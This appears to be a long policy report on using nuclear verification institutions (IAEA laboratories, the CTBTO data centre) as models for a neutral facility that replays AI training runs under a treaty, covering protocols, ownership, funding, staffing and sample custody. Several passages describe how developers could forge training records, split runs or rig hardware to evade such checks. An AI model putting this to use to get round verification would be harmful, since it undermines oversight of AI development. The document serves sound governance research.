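# International nuclear laboratories as models for a neutral facility to replay AI training runs

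## Replaying a training run, and what the IAEA laboratories and the International Data Centre do

A neutral replay facility is a proposed data centre, under joint or third-party control, in which inspectors would re-run pieces of an AI training run to check that its developer had described it truthfully. If states agreed by treaty to limit the size of the models they train, or the data they train them on, the facility is meant to let each state check the others without handing over its own secrets. No such facility is known to exist, but nuclear arms control has had institutions that do comparable work for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analyses samples from nuclear sites in its own laboratories in Austria and in partner laboratories elsewhere. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects measurements from stations around the world and processes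 them at its International Data Centre in Vienna. Whether these are good models for a replay facility depends on the details of how they work, and on how far a file of training data can be treated like a uranium sample or a seismic recording.

### How a replay works

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training usually begins with random weights. The computer takes a batch of data, calculates how to change each weight to make the model's output slightly better, applies the changes, and takes the next batch. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months, using many accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation. The developer saves the state of the model at intervals. The training record consists of these saved states, the data in the order they were used, the code, and the settings, including the seed of the random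 number generator. A segment is the part of the run between two consecutive saved states.

Anyone who holds the record can repeat part of the run. The inspected party (a state, with its companies) first gives the verifying party (the state or body that does the checking) a commitment to each piece of the record. A commitment is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the hash, but changing a single digit of the file changes the hash. The commitments therefore fix the inspected party's account of the run without revealing it. After receiving them, the verifying party picks some segments at random. For each one, a computer loads the saved state at the start of the segment, confirms that the state, data and code match their hashes, and repeats the recorded updates. It then compares the resulting state with the one in the record.

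The two will rarely match exactly, because small differences at the level of the hardware make even honest repetitions drift apart. So the test is one of closeness. Say the record gives the weights $W_{i+k}$ after $k$ updates from the saved state $W_i$, and the replay arrives at $W'_{i+k}$. The segment passes if

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \varepsilon$$

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The right side is the tolerance, the largest distance that still counts as agreement. How large it should be depends on hardware noise and the number of updates replayed.

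Replaying a whole training run would take as much computing as the original run, but replaying a random sample of its segments takes far less. Suppose a developer has falsified 5% of the segments and every false segment fails when replayed. Sixty random draws would then catch at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, however long the run was. If the developer needs to falsify only one segment in several thousand, the same number of draws would probably miss it.

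*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was an early description of how replay could support AI treaties (Chinchilla is a large language model from 2022). It proposes three layers, with replay in the second. On the chip, firmware would at random moments hash whatever part of the model's weights was in memory, and inspectors would later collect these hashes from a random sample of chips. At the data centre, the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for each collected hash, and replay would test whether the record was genuine. In the supply chain, governments would keep a directory of who owns which accelerators, so that no stock of chips escaped the sampling. Replay needs the other two layers because on its own it can show that a declared run happened as declared, but cannot detect an undeclared one.

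Shavit took the checking procedure from "proof of learning", a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let a developer prove that a model was its own work. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such proofs. Forgery is even harder to prevent under a treaty, because the forger knows the true record and, being a state, may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than the original training took. A developer might also present one long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last ended. Requiring every run to begin from weights generated from a short, known seed would stop that. Developers could also commit to their data and settings before training starts, when nobody can yet know what weights will result. Shavit did not see how to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance. The verifying party could also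 keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

None of this proves that the protocol is secure, and Shavit left finding a proof to future work. Three years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by technical readiness and classed this family of protocols as "requires R&D", which means plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also rated it a strong fit for a multilateral treaty. The questions of where to replay training runs and who should control the replay therefore concern a technique that is still unfinished.

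### Why the place matters

If the inspected party replayed the training run on its own machines, the verifying party would see only what those machines reported, and a rigged machine could return the recorded end state without computing anything. If the record went to the verifying party instead, a rival would hold the model's weights, the data and the methods. In principle, a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could avoid both problems by showing that a computation was done correctly without revealing what went into it. Shavit judged such proofs far too slow for long sequences of updates on models with billions of weights.

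Shavit proposed a third place, a "trusted cluster" cut off from outside networks and without permanent storage. A third party would maintain it, or both sides would oversee it together. The verifying party would enter the hashes, and the inspected party would enter the files. The cluster would check that they match, replay the chosen segments, and output only "passed" or "failed". A failure would lead to an investigation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* later listed neutral data centres, built and secured jointly by the parties, among several options. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but also count it among the things whose development has to start early.

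### Two nuclear institutions

Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for independently verifying that states use nuclear materials and technologies solely for peaceful purposes (IAEA, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, 2026) and do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Inspectors bring back samples of nuclear material and environmental samples, typically cloths wiped over surfaces at a site to pick up particles, known as swipe samples.

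The samples go to Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to partners. The site opened in 1962. It houses two safeguards laboratories and eight for farming, health and environmental work, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*. *Scientific Analysis for Development and Peace*, an older IAEA page, says that one laboratory determines the exact isotopic composition of nuclear samples, while technicians in the Clean Laboratory evaluate environmental ones. The composition can contradict a state's declaration. For example, uranium richer in the isotope 235 than anything the state has declared suggests unreported enrichment.

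Seibersdorf shares this work with the Network of Analytical Laboratories, a group of laboratories in member states that the IAEA has qualified to do it. The undated paper *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reports that Seibersdorf analysed nearly all of the nuclear material samples but had capacity for at most 20% of the environmental ones, and that the rest went to the network. The paper counted 25 laboratories in twelve states plus the European Commission, while *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page by the Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL), an American member, gives 26 in 14 countries. In Britain, according to UKNNL (2026), the country's national nuclear laboratory, inspectors' samples go to its own site at Preston and to AWE, the nuclear weapons establishment, at Aldermaston, so a laboratory that serves a weapons programme can evidently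 also serve an international inspectorate.

The test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, works with measurements rather than material, unlike the IAEA laboratories. Its treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and its International Monitoring System is designed to detect them. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the planned network has 321 stations and 16 radionuclide laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 of the stations were certified by the end of 2025. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record waves in the ground, the oceans and the air. Analysts use these records to locate an event and judge whether it was natural. The waves cannot reliably show that an explosion was nuclear, so the system also has radionuclide stations, which collect radioactive particles and gases, and laboratories to support them. *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network*, by Rozmaric,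 Nizamska and colleagues, lists national operators for these laboratories, and Britain's is again AWE.

All of this data goes to the International Data Centre. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, software first looks for signals at each station and then works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. States receive automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours. Human analysts then correct the lists and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radionuclides take longer because the wind may need days or weeks to carry them to a station. An expert-reviewed report follows about three days after the station has collected its sample. Every signatory state has a right to all the raw and processed data, and many have set up a National Data Centre to receive it and advise the government. The International Data Centre leaves it to governments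 to judge whether a state has tested a weapon.

The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and has 187 signatories, but it enters into force only 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it, and that has not happened. Strictly speaking, then, the CTBTO does not yet exist. A Preparatory Commission operates in Vienna instead, with a Provisional Technical Secretariat that began work in March 1997, and the data centre's formal task is to run and test the monitoring system in preparation for the treaty's entry into force. This is a mixed precedent for AI. States built and paid for a global verification system before the agreement it serves had legal force, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a replay facility early, but that system has been provisional for almost three decades.

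A replay facility would measure a small sample of something large, as the IAEA laboratories at Seibersdorf do, and its raw material would be data, as at the International Data Centre in Vienna. However, the Data Centre gives everything it receives to every signatory, and no inspected party is likely to accept that for a training record.

### The argument from analogy

The case for treating these institutions as models can be written as seven premises and a conclusion.

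1. **Joint ownership can be made acceptable.** Rival states will rely on a facility that none of them controls alone.
2. **Custody can be shown.** Inspectors can document and protect the path of a sample, or of a disk, from its place of origin to the machine that examines it.
3. **Data can be authenticated.** Whoever receives a measurement or a training record can establish where it came from and that nobody has altered it since.
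4. **Results from different laboratories can be compared.** Two laboratories with the same uranium, or two clusters with the same segment, will agree within a tolerance that both sides knew beforehand.
5. **Someone can be given authority to conclude.** When a result falls outside the tolerance, some person or body is entitled to say what that means.
6. **Secrets can be kept.** The examination yields its answer without passing the inspected party's other knowledge to its rivals.
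7. **Capacity can be built.** States can assemble enough equipment and staff, at a bearable cost, before the need for them has passed.

*Therefore* states could set up a neutral replay facility that does for training runs what the nuclear institutions do for uranium and explosions.

The conclusion depends on all seven premises, so one bad failure could defeat it. Each premise claims both that the nuclear institutions have handled a problem and that replay is similar enough for the same solution to work. The nuclear record can settle the first claim. Most of the doubt is about the second, and it is greater for some parts of the comparison than for others. For example, a hash protects a training record from later changes at least as well as a seal protects a bottle, but it doesn't show that the record was true when the developer made it.

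People who write about AI treaties have used the nuclear comparison for some time, mostly in a looser form. Shavit notes that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, much as the same accelerators can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and that states still found a way to verify how the centrifuges were used. Shavit also compares the number of inspectors needed with the IAEA's staff. If the world had ten million accelerators, it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 inspections per person each year, that would require about 232 inspectors, while the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The estimate leaves out the machines and staff needed to replay training runs.

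Ansari draws the parallel more systematically, noting that nuclear material and advanced chips are both dual-use, quantifiable and expensive to produce, and that both have concentrated supply chains. Ansari also adopts the IAEA's standard that a mechanism is secure enough if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The survey cites Mauricio Baker, who wrote in 2023 that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties to a level that nuclear arms control had already handled. It also considers Chemical Weapons Convention inspections and rules against money laundering. However, both Shavit and Ansari compare AI verification mainly with the IAEA's accounting and inspections, and say little about the laboratories that support the inspectors.

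Ansari states four limits to the nuclear analogy, and some matter more than others for a replay facility. Unlike nuclear material, chips are not radioactive or detectable at borders. This is a serious problem for finding undeclared hardware but a minor one for replaying a run that a state has declared. The IAEA works by consent and cannot enforce anything itself. A replay facility would be in the same position, since it could examine only the records the inspected party brought to it. The nuclear regime also took decades to build, and AI development may not allow that much time.

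The remaining limit affects the core of the proposal. Model weights are digital, so anyone who gains access to them can copy them. A uranium sample can reveal information its owner wants to keep private, but stealing one from Seibersdorf would not give the thief a reactor. Each complete saved state in a training record is a working copy of the model at that point in its training, and the facility has to load one to replay even a single segment.

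## Who owns, pays for and staffs the laboratories

The argument from analogy first assumes that rival states will rely on a facility that none of them controls alone. The two Vienna organisations are both called "international", but that label is not enough to support the assumption, because it covers five arrangements that different parties can hold. Someone owns the building and the instruments, and a state hosts them on its territory, within reach of its police. Someone funds the work, and someone employs the people who operate the equipment. Someone also controls the facility by deciding what it examines, by what rules, and who may enter. One government is usually behind all five in a national laboratory, whereas each of the nuclear institutions divides them differently.

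| | Seibersdorf laboratories | NWAL partner laboratory | IMS station | International Data Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | IAEA | A government or, in one case, a university | The host state, or another state responsible for the station | CTBTO, for the equipment |
| **Host** | Austria | The laboratory's own country | One of 89 states | Austria |
| **Funding** | Mainly dues from IAEA members | The owner provides the laboratory; payment for samples is unclear | CTBTO dues for most types; hosts bear the running costs of auxiliary seismic stations | CTBTO dues |
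| **Operator** | IAEA staff | National employees | A local institution, often under contract to the CTBTO | CTBTO staff |
| **Control** | IAEA, which answers to its members | The owner runs the laboratory; the IAEA qualifies it and chooses its samples | The CTBTO sets the standards; the host controls access to the site | A commission of all signatory states |

In all four cases, rival states belong to an organisation that owns some equipment and sets the rules for much more equipment owned by individual states. The rival states do not jointly own a laboratory in any of these cases. Under Article IV of the test-ban treaty, for example, the organisation's secretariat has authority over the monitoring system, but the states that host the stations, or take responsibility for them, own and operate them.

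According to the CTBTO, 50 of the 89 host states have signed a formal agreement or arrangement about their facilities, and 42 of these are in force. They regulate maintenance and upgrades and exempt the organisation from taxes and customs duties. More than half of the hosts have no such agreement in force, yet most of the stations have passed certification. The system can evidently run for years on voluntary cooperation, but the organisation would have little it could enforce if a host stopped cooperating.

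An organisation can also use a single instrument that another owns. The French atomic energy commission (CEA) has lent the CTBTO a detector for radioactive xenon, the SPALAX-NG (CTBTO, 2025). The detector is in the CTBTO's training centre, where staff and station operators learn to use it.

### The partner laboratories

The IAEA owns the laboratories at Seibersdorf but also needs partner laboratories to do its work. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* lists 25 partners, the IAEA's newest published count, from 2024. SRNL gives a slightly higher count that is probably older. Totals also depend on what is counted, because the IAEA qualifies laboratories separately for five kinds of work, including work on environmental samples, nuclear material and heavy water.

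In the decade before 2024, the number of environmental samples rose from about 300 to about 600 a year, while the network hardly grew. Seibersdorf handles at most 20% of them, so laboratories that the IAEA does not own must now analyse at least 480 a year. One of these laboratories is at the University of Western Australia. It belongs to the research network Microscopy Australia, which calls it the only university laboratory in the world qualified for this work. The laboratory joined the IAEA's network in 2012, and the IAEA later thanked it for being able to double its contribution from 20 to 40 samples a year. Forty samples is about one-fifteenth of the world total, so losing even a small partner would matter.

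The United States supplies seven of the network's 26 laboratories, by SRNL's count. Six belong to the Department of Energy, which is also responsible for American nuclear weapons, and one belongs to the armed forces. Neither SRNL nor the IAEA paper names any Russian or Chinese partners, though the network may include some.

Rivals' participation in the test-ban system is easier to document. The radionuclide laboratories that support its stations are separate from the IAEA's network. Rozmaric and colleagues list Russia's defence ministry as the operator of the Russian laboratory. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs the American one, and the CEA runs the French one. In 2025 the CTBTO certified an infrasound station in China and made maintenance visits to two radionuclide stations there.

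It is less clear who pays the partner laboratories. The CTBTO had 14 of its 16 radionuclide laboratories under contract at the end of 2025, along with 151 stations, and some states also contribute money for running their own certified stations. For the IAEA's network, neither SRNL nor Microscopy Australia says what the analyses cost or who pays for them. The IAEA looks for new partners through "support programmes", in which member states offer help with safeguards, so the laboratories' owners probably pay at least for the buildings and instruments. If so, the IAEA gets a large amount of expensive capacity that doesn't appear in its own budget, and the states that provide it can withdraw it.

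### Who works there

The staff at Seibersdorf and in the International Data Centre are international civil servants, employed by the organisation and barred from taking instructions from their own governments. The CTBTO had 325 staff on fixed-term appointments at the end of 2025, including 103 in the data centre's division and 78 in the monitoring system's. It recruits as widely as possible across its signatory states. Of the 221 professional staff, 38.5% came from North America and Western Europe, 19.5% from Eastern Europe, 14% from Africa, and 11.3% from South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East. The rest came from Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. Every region is represented, but the staff are not balanced between any particular pair of rivals, as a replay facility's would need to be if two states dominated the treaty.

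The CTBTO also limits how long its professional staff may serve. In CTBTO (2013), a history of the secretariat's first fifteen years, its then head Tibor Tóth recalls that practically all the professional staff had to be replaced in the first round of these limits, around 2006. North Korea announced its first nuclear test that same year, when the monitoring system was about 60% ready, and by Tóth's account the organisation coped. Rotation presumably stops any one country's experts from staying permanently, and it sends trained people back to the national data centres, but it also means experienced staff must leave when their terms run out.

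States can also reject individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. If the state objects, the agency proposes someone else. Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

These rules do not cover the people who analyse most of the environmental samples or look after the monitoring stations. They work for a national laboratory, a university or a ministry, which hires and promotes them by its own rules. The IAEA can decide which laboratory receives a sample, but it cannot insist that the analysts there come from a mix of countries. Because it cannot rely on the staff being independent, it gets its assurance mainly from the tests a laboratory must pass to qualify and from checks on its results.

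### If the host seizes the building

If Austria, or an army occupying it, took over both sites, the IAEA would lose the place where it analyses nearly all of its nuclear material samples, though its partners could carry on with most of the environmental ones. The test-ban system would lose its central processing, but its stations are elsewhere and every signatory has a right to the raw data. The seizure would interrupt verification, but whoever carried it out would gain no weapon and little that was both secret and usable. This may be part of why states have been content to leave so much in one small country.

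Whoever seized a replay facility, by contrast, might get a working model. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, accept that a host can always take a site by force and that any scheme must allow for it. Letting the parties post their own guards, as embassies do, would not prevent a seizure. Even without force, the host could restrict which people and equipment enter and monitor signals coming out. They therefore prefer a host state without strong ties to either side. They also suggest building several facilities in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close the only one.

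As a last resort, each party might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device in the facility that can hold data, without asking the other. This would protect the models, but a party that expected to fail a replay could wipe the devices to avoid the result. The damage would be limited, because the facility would hold only copies and the commitments would still determine what the inspected party had to bring next time. A treaty could require a fresh replay elsewhere after any wipe, and treat a refusal as grounds for an investigation.

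### If the largest contributor stops paying

The IAEA bases its members' dues on the scale that the UN uses for its own budget, adjusted for differences in membership, and gives some states partial relief on the cost of safeguards. Large economies therefore pay most. According to Carlson and Tilemann (2026), the United States and China together account for 45% of the annual budget, or roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly failed to pay on time.

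In November 2025 the EU told the IAEA's board that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, had described a serious shortage of cash (EU, 2025). Unpaid dues reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the regular assessment for 2025, according to a later EU statement on that year's accounts. In June 2026 Grossi warned that without significant payments soon the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that more than half of the members had not yet paid and that Grossi said the money would last only until mid-August.

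The CTBTO has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its budget is $139.3 million for both 2025 and 2026, at the exchange rate it uses for budgeting. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 94% to 95% a year earlier. If the dues equalled the budget, about $22 million was unpaid. China and Russia had paid in full by then, but the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists the United States among the 20 states that had paid only in part. *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists China and Russia among the states that had paid part of their 2026 dues by 23 August. It does not list the United States among those states or among the 95 that had paid in full, so the CTBTO had apparently recorded no American payment for the year.

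Some of this may be policy rather than slow payment. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, writes that two leading nonproliferation agencies face such limits, although the State Department has identified them as serving American security. There is a precedent at the CTBTO, where the United States had lost its vote over $38 million in arrears dating back to 2002 (The Washington Times, 2007). The United States was then responsible for nearly a quarter of the organization's $100 million budget. Officials in Vienna were less worried about the lost vote than about the unfinished network of stations and the risk that other countries would follow the American example.

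The usual penalty for not paying dues is losing the right to vote. At the IAEA, this can happen to members more than two years in arrears, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). But suspending a member's vote brings in no money, and two years is a long time for a laboratory to wait. The other defence against unpaid dues is a reserve. The EU supports a proposal to raise the IAEA's Working Capital Fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or one month's worth, but the dues outstanding for 2025 equalled nearly four months of that budget.

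There is also little slack to absorb a shortfall. The Korea Times traces the pressure on budgets to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the main Western contributors. In the 1980s the group began to insist on "zero real growth" across the UN system, which let budgets rise only with inflation. It later moved to "zero nominal growth", which doesn't let them rise at all. The CTBTO's 2026 budget follows the second rule, so inflation reduces what the organisation can buy.

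Late payment would be more dangerous for a replay facility because the largest payers would probably also be the states with the most training runs to check. A party that expected an awkward result could slow the checks by withholding payment, without refusing access. Annual dues on the UN model therefore seem unsuitable. The parties could instead pay several years' costs into a fund before the first replay, on terms that stop any party from withdrawing its share. The fund would keep a dispute over one result from quickly shutting down the machines, though it would not make the facility permanent.

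### If the laboratory belongs to the state under inspection

An American laboratory might be asked to analyse a swipe sample from an American plant. The IAEA can avoid this by sending the sample to a laboratory in another country. By SRNL's count, excluding all seven American laboratories would still leave 19 in 13 countries. The test-ban organisation cannot move a station in this way, and the state that hosts a station may be the one that sets off an explosion. But the waves from a large enough explosion also reach stations in other countries, so a host that tampered with its own instruments would still have to explain what those stations recorded.

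Neither remedy is available for replay in the same form. A training run produces no signal like a seismic wave that would reveal its contents to another country. Neither party would accept a cluster that belonged to the other, so the remaining options are laboratories in third countries or one site that both sides watch. A network of third-country laboratories would let the verifying party get a second opinion, which Harack and colleagues think could be useful when a result is in dispute. But each additional replay laboratory is one more place from which a model could leak, whereas another uranium laboratory adds capacity at little risk to the state that supplied the sample.

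The case for a partner network is therefore weaker for replay than for uranium. It might still work for runs whose weights the developer has already published, where a leak would do no harm.

### Accelerators that one side made

Even if a facility owned its accelerators outright, the countries using it might not trust them. If an American firm had designed the chips, China would worry during replays of Chinese runs that a hidden function was leaking the weights, and during replays of American runs that the chips had been built to report agreement. The French xenon detector is of limited help as a precedent because lending an instrument settles who may use it, but not whether its maker has tampered with it.

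If the parties cannot check the chips together during manufacture, Harack and colleagues see two options. The parties could use chips that both sides can inspect properly, which would most likely be older and slower, or they could accept that nobody can rule out a hidden function. Older chips would slow the replay and may also differ from the hardware the developer trained on, making close agreement with the original run harder to expect. Harack and colleagues also raise the possibility of recording network traffic on systems from each side and a third party, installed next to one another, with an alarm that sounds when their records disagree. The same idea could be tried with accelerators by replaying a segment on chips from different makers, if the tolerance could be set tightly enough to distinguish sabotage from ordinary hardware noise.

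Ownership could also discourage states from leaving the agreement. If states gradually moved equal amounts of their own AI accelerators into neutral territory, each would risk losing them by leaving. Harack and colleagues count this as an advantage of larger neutral data centres that train and run models as well as checking them. They are fairly confident about pooling in general, and point to the European Coal and Steel Community, in which states put industries central to their security under common rules. They take no position on whether verification needs an international institution, but they think institutions are particularly valuable once three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. Two states might therefore manage with a jointly guarded building and a contract.

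### Where the specialists would come from

The CTBTO could draw on seismologists and radiochemists from universities and government laboratories. It grew from nine people in March 1997 to about ninety by the end of that year, although its first head, Wolfgang Hoffmann, says staff held lower positions and were paid less than in comparable organisations (CTBTO, 2013). A replay facility would need people who know how to run very large training jobs, and most of them work for the firms whose runs it would check. It would have to compete with those firms on pay or borrow their staff.

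A replay facility could borrow engineers from governments, perhaps in matched numbers from each side. The CTBTO does something similar with "cost-free experts", specialists whom states provide at their own expense. Borrowed engineers would depend on an inspected party for their salaries, so each side would want its own people watching the other's. National AI safety institutes and universities could supply some staff with weaker ties to the developers.

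Limiting how long staff can serve would be riskier at a replay facility than at the CTBTO. Analysts who leave the CTBTO take home knowledge of data that every signatory could already see, but engineers who leave a replay facility might take home a rival's training methods, which the facility is meant to protect. Longer service would reduce this risk but lose the benefits of rotation.

How the laboratory is staffed depends largely on how many people need to see secret information. A technician can replace a failed power supply without reading a training record, and an automatic replay outputs only whether a segment passed. Harack and colleagues propose running automatic checks of this kind under confidential computing, a hardware feature that hides data from whoever operates the machine while letting both sides confirm which code is running. They suggest that human assessors could supplement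 these checks by filling gaps until better automatic tests exist, applying judgement that narrow tests lack, looking for holes in the results, and taking over when a test finds a problem or the verifying party raises a challenge. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms.

Human assessors are a security risk because their memories can't be wiped like a computer's. Under the scheme that Harack and colleagues sketch, the inspected party would have to approve each piece of data an assessor sees, and the assessor could send out only one bit per judgement, compliant or not. How to send the bit is an open question, and one of their suggestions is a flag that observers can see from far outside the building. What the assessor remembers would still need protection afterwards. A moderate rule would bar former assessors from working for any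 state or major AI firm for a certain number of years. An extreme rule would have them live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks, with the inspected party checking the isolation.

Harack and colleagues consider the extreme version unworkable in most situations. They reserve it for a dispute that could bring down an important agreement and that no automatic test can settle, when a few people and their governments might accept the hardship. To ease the hardship somewhat, assessors could see the most sensitive material early and do low-stakes work for the rest of their isolation. The moderate rule is more plausible but still expensive. An AI specialist barred from working for governments and the major firms has few employers left, so the facility would probably have to keep paying people after they left.

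Replay may require few such assessors. A training record consists mostly of very large digital objects, such as training datasets and finished models, and Harack and colleagues doubt that a person can learn much from the largest objects beyond what software already reports. Assessors would more likely be needed to find out why a particular segment failed, which might mean reading a few files of code and settings. These files are short enough for a person to understand, but they may also contain the methods that a developer most wants to hide.

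## How nuclear samples travel from the inspected site to the laboratory

The analogy also depends on custody, the protection of evidence on its way from the inspected site to the machine that examines it, because a laboratory can judge only what reaches it. The IAEA has protected swipe samples in this way since the 1990s. After bombing destroyed a nuclear facility in Iraq, inspectors could no longer collect conventional samples, so they wiped cotton towels over items from the ruins. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check* (2017), the towels carried uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Depleted uranium contains less, low enriched uranium more, and highly enriched uranium at least 20%.

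Swipes are now routine. *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (Wagman, 2022) counts over 470 environmental samples in 2021 and over 700 samples of nuclear material. The nuclear material samples usually contain grams of uranium or at most milligrams of plutonium. They travel to Seibersdorf in sealed containers and stay there, while most swipes go on to the partner laboratories.

### The right to take a sample

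Under the standard safeguards agreement, inspectors can take samples in the declared facilities they inspect. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples there. If one of these states cannot give inspectors access to a location the IAEA has named for sampling, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request nearby or by other means.

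In 2003, the IAEA asked to take swipe samples at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, which had made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran had no additional protocol in force, so it did not have to declare the workshop (IAEA, 2003). The agency could only appeal to Iran's stated policy of transparency, and Iran at first declined. A treaty on AI training would have the same gap if it let inspectors replay declared runs but gave them no right to demand records from data centres that had declared no runs.

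### From the clean kit to the sealed bag

Staff at Seibersdorf pack the swipe sampling kits in a clean room. Each kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton cloths and some zip-lock bags. Inspectors open the sealed package only at the place they are about to sample. This guards against accidental contamination, a serious risk because the instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. It protects less well against a dishonest employee, who could put particles on a cloth before sealing the kit. Testing an unused cloth from the same kit might expose that, but only if the employee had contaminated the whole batch.

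The inspectors may have been in another nuclear plant a few days earlier, so before they start, they swipe their own clothing with a cloth to account for any particles they have brought with them. If the state later claims that uranium in a sample came from an inspector's jacket, the laboratory can check that cloth for it. During sampling, the inspectors work in pairs, with one handling the dirty cloths and the other the equipment. Wagman says this is to prevent contamination, but it also makes it harder for one inspector to plant something.

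Inspectors wipe surfaces at various locations several times. The repeated samples reduce the risk of reading too much into one stray particle, and they give the IAEA enough material for more than one laboratory. A state that wants to hide something has its best chance before this step, when it can scrub the floor or replace the walls, but it may still fail. Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's laboratory for environmental samples, compared a nuclear facility to a kitchen, where a speck of dust always remains no matter how much you clean.

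Each cloth goes into its own plastic bag, which stops particles from moving between cloths. The bags and their paperwork go into a larger bag, which stays sealed until it reaches the IAEA. The larger bag is delivered by hand or shipped by a secure route, according to Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample*. Its seal guards against a courier or customs officer adding particles or exchanging a cloth. A state could still make the bag disappear, but the IAEA would notice the loss and could ask to sample again.

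### Screening, coding and analysis

All swipes go to Seibersdorf first, including those that a partner laboratory will analyse. Staff there screen them for isotopes that emit gamma rays, as described in *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples* (2008), a paper from an American partner. The IAEA has also screened swipes with X-ray fluorescence, which can detect minute amounts of uranium. IAEA (2002) shows a technician preparing samples from Iraq for this method. Information analysts use the screening results to assign the samples to at least two laboratories and to write the laboratories' instructions.

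Because everything passes through one building at Seibersdorf, someone there who swapped the cloths before distribution could mislead both laboratories into agreeing on the wrong answer. Replicates would not reveal the swap if they had all arrived in the same bag. At this stage, the inspected state has to trust the IAEA's staff and internal controls.

The IAEA does not have to trust its partner laboratories as much, because it replaces the names of the country and the site with a code. Most partners belong to governments, and an analyst who knew where a cloth came from might want to incriminate a rival or protect an ally. *Swipe Check* lists Russia and the United States among the countries with affiliated laboratories in 2017, so analysts at different laboratories could be tempted to favor different countries. An analyst who does not know the country cannot tell which result would serve their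 government. They also cannot tell a real sample from the blind test samples that the IAEA mixes in. However, the code does not conceal what is on the cloth, and an analyst might make a good guess at where it came from if an unusual mixture of isotopes arrived soon after news of an inspection.

The laboratories use two methods. In bulk analysis they dissolve the whole cloth and measure how much uranium and plutonium it held and the average isotopic composition, which takes three to four weeks per sample. In particle analysis they vacuum microscopic particles off the cloth and measure them one by one, usually within a few days. The difference matters when a cloth carries a mixture. Suppose 0.1% of the uranium on it is 90% enriched and the rest is natural. The average is then

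$$0.999 \times 0.71\% + 0.001 \times 90\% \approx 0.80\%$$

which looks like very slightly enriched uranium. Particle analysis could find the 90% grains themselves.

Samples take longer to process than to measure because they wait in a queue. In 2024 the average environmental sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, and *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* attributes the delay mainly to the partner laboratories' limited throughput.

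The laboratories send their results to a secure database at the IAEA, where analysts compare them with the state's declaration. Results from American laboratories also go into a database belonging to the United States' network of laboratories, according to *Bulk Analysis*. If the coding works, American officials with access to that database can learn what was on a cloth but not where it came from. If a laboratory falsified its result, the other laboratory assigned to the sample could contradict it, unless the two had colluded.

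Bulk analysis destroys the cloth it measures, so an untouched spare from the same surface would let both sides test again if the state disputed the result. Kits with six to ten cloths make it easy to set one aside, although neither Wagman nor *Swipe Check* mentions a stored spare. Whoever kept it would need to protect it as carefully as the originals, since a contaminated spare could discredit a correct result.

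### Air filters from the test-ban stations

The CTBTO also moves physical samples, but radionuclide stations collect them rather than inspectors. A station pumps at least 12,000 cubic metres of air through a filter each day (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012, *CTBTO*). It lets the filter stand for up to a day, measures its gamma rays for at least 20 hours and sends the spectrum to the International Data Centre. At a manual station, a local operator changes and prepares the filter.

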